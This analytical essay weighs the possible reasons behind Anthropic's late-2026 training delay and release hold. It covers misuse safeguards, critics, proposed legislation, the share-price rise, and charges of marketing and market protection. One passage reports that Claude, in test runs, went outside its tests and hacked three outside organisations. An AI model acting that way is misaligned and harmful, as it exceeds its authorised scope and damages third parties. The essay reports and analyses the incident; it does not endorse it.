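Anthropic's wording makes a rule change somewhat more likely, but the company has published too little to tell. Mathur writes in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company raised the standards a model must meet before training, and Business Today says the release hold will last until its misuse systems reach a higher standard. Applying the new standard to Fable 5.2 would show whether the rule changed. If Fable 5.2 would fail, the criterion changed in November, but if it would pass and only a stronger unreleased model fails, only the result changed.

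### Incidents, critics and Congress

Amodei said that neither a security incident nor a credible concern about one caused the training delay. His denial, as Lotz (2026) reports it in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, doesn't address whether one led to the release hold. Nolan mentions rumours, from the previous weekend, that Anthropic had found a way to break encryption with AI. The company hadn't confirmed them and some experts thought them overblown, so they deserve little weight.

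The summer's incidents are a more likely reason for the hold, but they fit the training delay better. In July, Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that Claude had hacked three outside organisations. Claude had gone outside its tests with no criminal customer involved, which is a problem of alignment and containment. The hold, by contrast, is supposed to last until Anthropic gets better at catching misuse.

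Former allies were also attacking Anthropic. Several safety researchers had broken with it, and a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety declared that it wasn't a safe AI lab. On 19 November, the day its shares began trading, more than 100 people protested outside its headquarters, calling for a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build their own successors. Anthropic did announce an experimental 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model in research on more capable ones. That wait looks like a response to the critics, but a hold on sales to the public doesn't, because models can help to build their successors inside the company without being on sale.

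The order of events also rules out the November protest as a cause of the training delay. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic's prospectus of 26 October already said that the company had "recently" chosen to delay pretraining by more than a month. Earlier criticism, such as the resignation of the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon in September, could have contributed. The date on which Anthropic decided on the hold is not public, so the timing can't rule out the protest as a cause of the hold.

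Legislation has stronger support as an explanation for the hold. Amodei describes Anthropic's voluntary actions as first steps toward following the law he wants and as showing that the company believes in that law's principles. An Associated Press report carried by WPXI quotes his proposal to block models that reach certain capabilities "without corresponding improvements in safety and security". Anthropic voluntarily did much the same by holding back models until its safeguards caught up. Lotz adds that power in Washington was about to shift and that calls for restrictions were growing, so Anthropic had reason to expect a more receptive Congress.

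The regulation explanation therefore passes its hoop test, in the version where a developer holds back to shape a rule. But Amodei may have decided on the hold for other reasons and then noticed that it illustrated his proposal. A draft of the essay from before the decision, or a planning note that lists actions to announce alongside the bill, would help distinguish between these explanations.

### The 15.9% rise

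Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on 30 November to close at $106.45. The company had raised about $81 billion when it went public less than two weeks earlier. A cynic could conclude that it announced restraint to please its new shareholders.

The shares had other reasons to rise that day. MSCI, which compiles stock indexes, was adding Anthropic to its global indexes at the close of trading. This triggers automatic buying by funds that have to hold every company in an index, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic To Join MSCI Large Cap And FTSE Global Indexes*. MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Stock Jumps 15.9%* also cites an analyst's estimate that Anthropic's annualised revenue could approach $89.1 billion by December, up from $81 billion at the end of October. That article lists the training delay as bad news for the shares, while a second automated article from the same site,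 *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Shares Gap Up*, calls it neutral and mentions a wider recovery in AI stocks.

The shares opened at $96.62, up $4.74 from the previous close, with the essay already in the news. That was a third of the day's gain, and the rest came later. Some investors may have needed time to read the 4,000-word essay, but we would also expect late buying before an index change at the close. If the prospectus had already disclosed the training delay, only the hold and the policy proposals were new to investors who had read it.

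An event study is the usual way to separate such causes. The analyst subtracts the rise that the shares would probably have had anyway:

unexplained rise = actual rise − (usual sensitivity × rise in similar shares)

If AI shares rose 4% that day and Anthropic's usually move one and a half times as much, the rise in AI shares would account for 6 percentage points of Anthropic's gain. The index change, the revenue estimate and the essay would together account for the other 9.9 points. But we can't confidently estimate how much Anthropic's shares usually move with other AI shares, because they had traded on only six earlier days, during which the company's value fell from a peak of about $2 trillion to roughly $1.3 trillion.

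Even if the essay caused the entire rise, that would show what investors thought of the hold, not Anthropic's reasons for it. Investors couldn't see those reasons, so a large rise was almost equally likely whatever those reasons were. If we put the chance at 6% with a financial motive and 5% without one, the likelihood ratio is 1.2, which is less than one decibel of evidence.

Stronger evidence would show what executives expected before the decision. The little public evidence suggests they saw the decision as a financial risk. According to Tech Trenches, the prospectus warned that safety measures could slow the company's progress relative to competitors and reduce revenue. Such warnings are routine, but this one accompanied a specific delay. A banker's memo predicting that shareholders would reward the hold, if one surfaced, would outweigh the warning.

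### Marketing and market protection

Tech Trenches makes the strongest version of the charge that Anthropic's warnings are marketing. The warnings keep coming close to product launches and financing events. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's first essay on pacing, and Fable 5.2 ten days before the flotation. The products that bring in money this quarter came out on schedule, while the delayed training run is one that nobody outside the company can see. Anthropic is the only source for the run's original and new dates, and it alone decides when its safeguards are good enough. Tech Trenches believes that the training run was delayed, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, and concedes that nobody can prove the timing was deliberate.

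A busy company has a launch or a financing event most months, so coincidences are easy to find. The market debut also doesn't fully fit the marketing charge. If Anthropic had wanted to use its reputation for restraint to sell shares, it should have publicised the delay before 19 November, but it disclosed the delay only among the risk factors in its prospectus. However, legal limits on what a company may say while selling shares could explain that.

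Anthropic replies that restraint has cost it money. Dianne Penn, one of its product heads, told CNBC that the company had called for setting the pace of development and had never proposed a complete pause, according to UA.News' *Anthropic unveils Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*. That answers the charge of inconsistency, but not the charge that the pace suits Anthropic. Amodei's list of nine costly decisions addresses the second charge more directly. It includes the four months in which Anthropic held back Mythos, and biological safeguards so strict that rivals sometimes use them as a selling point against the company. A company could choose strict safeguards for its image, but it would have little reason to keep them so strict that it loses sales.

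Outsiders need some way to check such claims. Anthropic has let in independent evaluators, who could in principle confirm when it planned a release and why it waited. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, welcomes this but thinks the promise of employee-like access no longer fully holds, partly because developers have intellectual property to hide. He wants far more caution than Amodei does, and he thinks the company sometimes, but not always, does the right thing when that hurts it in the short term.

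The charge of market protection concerns the law Amodei wants. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argues that regulating frontier developers, who can afford large legal teams, lets the incumbents write the rules and shut everyone else out. A leaked draft bill adds to the suspicion. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic had been promoting the draft in Congress, and it would have let only the Commerce Department ask a judge to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. It would also have overridden some state rules. After criticism, an Anthropic policy employee said the company would revise the part on state rules, and Amodei writes in his essay that states should be free to go further in most areas.

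Anthropic can answer that its proposals spare small companies. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a cold war playbook* describes an earlier set of proposals that would cover only developers who train models with more than 10^25 computing operations and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research, so Argil's customers would notice no change. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic also recommended that government and industry develop safeguards together so that developers can share cyber capabilities widely. A company hoping to keep those capabilities scarce would be unlikely to recommend this.

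The exemption doesn't protect a company that is growing into a rival. If the rules cost $50 million a year to follow, they would take 5% of the research budget of a developer that has just reached the $1 billion line. Anthropic took in $33.24 billion in the first nine months of 2026, or about $50 million every ten hours.

Market protection is a plausible reason for the proposed law, but it doesn't explain the hold well. The law would also bind Google, while the hold binds only Anthropic, at a time when Google says that Neon ranks first on an index of coding agents. If customers leave for Google and Anthropic still keeps its new models back until the classifiers improve, commercial advantage will be very hard to defend as the reason. If Anthropic instead drops the hold after losing customers, without better test results, Tech Trenches will have evidence of a commercial motive, which it now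 lacks.
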